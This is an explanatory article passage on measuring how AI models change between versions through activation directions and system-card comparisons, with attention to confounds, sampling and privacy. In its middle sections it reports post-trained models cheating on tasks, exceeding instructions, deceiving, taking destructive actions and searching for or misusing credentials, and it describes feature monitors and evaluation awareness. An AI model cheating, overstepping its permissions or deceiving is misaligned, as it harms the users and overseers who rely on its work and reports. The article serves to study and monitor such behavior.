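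Testing many directions adds false alarms. An operator who tests 171 emotion vectors in each of 20 subject groups runs 3,420 tests and should expect about 171 significant results at the 5% level even if nothing has changed. It is better to choose a few directions in advance and decide how large a shift would matter. The usual week-to-week variation with the same model is a sensible minimum for that shift.

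### What Anthropic's system cards compare

Anthropic's 2026 system cards contain several comparisons between model versions or stages of training. Some use activations, while others use only a model's judgment of the text.

| Comparison | Measure | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 at several stages of training | Activations | Test prompts and training tasks |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5: signs of welfare | Text | Simulated conversations |
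| Mythos Preview and its base model: emotion and persona vectors | Activations | The same partial transcripts |
| Mythos Preview and earlier models: emotion vectors | Activations | 450 test questions |
| Mythos 5.1 and earlier models: cheating, lying and misuse of passwords | Text | Training transcripts |
| Mythos 5.1 and other models: expressed emotion | Text | Real conversations |

None of these cards compares model versions by their activations on customers' conversations, as an operator tracking a direction over time would want to do. They still show how the same problems arise in practice.

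Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a search for the sparse autoencoder features whose activity rose or fell most during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests, and features for AI in science fiction became less active on tests of misbehavior by agents. Most of the examples fit the aims of the training. A less obvious example was a feature for spiritual content, which became more active across many kinds of tests. The method can also find unwelcome changes, as it did earlier when it revealed a sharp rise in evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But researchers picked these examples by hand from the features that changed most, so the examples can help them choose what to test next but don't measure how much the model changed overall.

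For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the base model and the final model on identical partial transcripts. Most emotion vectors were about equally active in both, while persona vectors for careful, rigorous thinking were more active in the final model. Because both models were given the same text, a change in users can't explain the difference.

The direction itself remains a possible cause. In steering experiments, individual features often had different effects on behavior at different stages of post-training. This made it hard for Anthropic to explain changes in behavior by rises or falls in a feature's activity, because a feature that became 20% more active could also affect the model differently.

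Anthropic used a similar replay to compare behavior, cutting off transcripts just before a post-trained model misbehaved and having both the base model and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and exceeded instructions more often than the base model, but deceived and took destructive actions modestly less often. Selecting transcripts where a post-trained model had misbehaved probably inflates the final model's rates relative to the base model's, so the decreases are more convincing than the increases.

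To monitor training, Anthropic recorded the highest activation of selected features in each sampled transcript and flagged any above the 99th percentile of a calibration set. If training transcripts resembled the calibration set, each feature would exceed its threshold in about 1% of them. A higher rate could mean that the model had changed, but it could also come from new training tasks. Some features also activated only because the model was reading about a concept or writing fiction. Anthropic had Claude group the flagged transcripts and removed the groups with these spurious activations before people reviewed the most worrying ones. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic estimated that a feature for panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, excluding spurious cases. Many of these episodes contained no expressed distress, so someone reading the text would have missed them.

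The mix of conversations can affect a measured rate more than the model does. Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview thought it was being tested, using a model trained to describe activations in words. In simulated audits, 7.6% of turns showed such signs in the activations or the text. In 465 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) did. In a log that mixes the two, increasing the share of audit turns from 5% to 10% would raise the overall rate from about 0.6% to 1.0% without any change in the model.

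Mythos 5.1 is an even clearer case, although the measure was a classifier that read the text. Anthropic looked for episodes in which the model used or searched for passwords and other credentials it should not have. In a fixed set of older training environments, the classifier flagged less than 0.01% of episodes for every model, and none for Mythos 5.1. Over Mythos 5.1's full training mix, it flagged 0.43%. Comparing that figure with an older model's rate on the fixed set would suggest a more than fortyfold increase. Comparing models only on the fixed set avoids this error but misses whatever went wrong in the new environments, some of which showed a login screen and gave no password, which rewarded guessing.

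A model shows grader awareness when it writes about how its work will be graded. Episode length changed during training, and models mention graders more often in longer episodes, so Anthropic split the episodes by length and by whether they involved agentic coding. Within these groups, the rates of grader awareness stayed fairly constant. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 also had similar rates on matched coding tasks.

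The only comparison on real conversations used Clio, Anthropic's tool for producing aggregate statistics from private chats. Clio rated the emotion the assistant expressed in about 20,000 conversations per model on each of two products, all from the same period. On Claude.ai, 1.5% of Mythos 5.1's conversations were negative, about the same as for most other models. At that sample size, a difference of about 0.25 percentage points between two models would be statistically significant. But Mythos 5.1's conversations came from tests before its release and the others from ordinary traffic, so matching the period did not guarantee similar users or requests.

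Anthropic has since released another version. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the welfare assessment in that version's system card.

### Private logs and deleted conversations

Replay requires old conversations, which operators can't always keep. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable. Fable 5.1's system card is dated September 1, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9. An operator that deleted everything after 30 days could not run September's conversations through the version released in November.

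What the operator keeps determines which comparisons remain possible.

| Kept from each conversation | Possible later |
|---|---|
| Full text | Replay through any version, with any direction |
| Activations | Scores on new directions, but only for the old version |
| Score and subject group | Trends for the original direction and version |

Storing activations instead of text doesn't make the data anonymous. Anthropic's method of describing activations in words sometimes invents details, but it often conveys what a conversation is about, so stored activations need the same protection as the conversations themselves. Keeping only scores reveals much less about users, but it makes rebuilding the direction impossible.

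One solution is to keep a replay set from users who have agreed to it, and delete the rest. People who agree may differ from those who don't, so the operator should compare the two groups' scores while both sets of conversations still exist. Removing names and other personal details also changes the text and therefore the activations. Scoring a sample before and after redaction shows how much this affects the scores. If the redaction rules change between two months, the operator has to apply the same rules to both months' conversations, or the scores may shift for that reason alone.

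A change in sampling method can cause a similar false shift. Drawing replies at random gives a 100-turn conversation 100 times the weight of a one-turn conversation, while drawing conversations at random weights them equally. Switching between these methods can change the average even if the users and the model stay the same. Privacy rules that suppress small groups create a different problem, because they are most likely to remove rare conversations from the statistics.

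### What outsiders can check

Outsiders don't have access to a closed model's activations or logs. They can send the same prompts to each version and compare the replies, but this only tests for changes in behavior, not in a direction's score. They also need to know which model produced each reply. In the coding test described above, most of the responses came from Opus 4.8, and someone without that information would have attributed them to Fable 5.1.

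Outside reviewers can also assess the documentation. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google on transparency and verifiability, but did not test the models. Such a review can show whether a developer has described a comparison well enough to judge it, but not whether the numbers are right.

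As an internal check for the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked it whether the draft alignment assessment was fair. Mythos 5 reported that the figures it had checked matched the underlying data, and its reservations were about what Anthropic had left out. This gives some protection against careless errors, but it isn't an independent audit, because Anthropic developed the model.

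A stronger arrangement would let an outside auditor run an agreed analysis inside the developer's systems and publish only aggregate figures. For each version, these should include the scores on the reference set and, for every subject group, the number of conversations, the average score and the number of conversations above a fixed threshold. Anyone could then repeat the calculation that separated the 0.30 from the 0.12. The developer would also have to disclose whether it rebuilt the direction for the new version and, if so, how the new direction performed on the matched tests.
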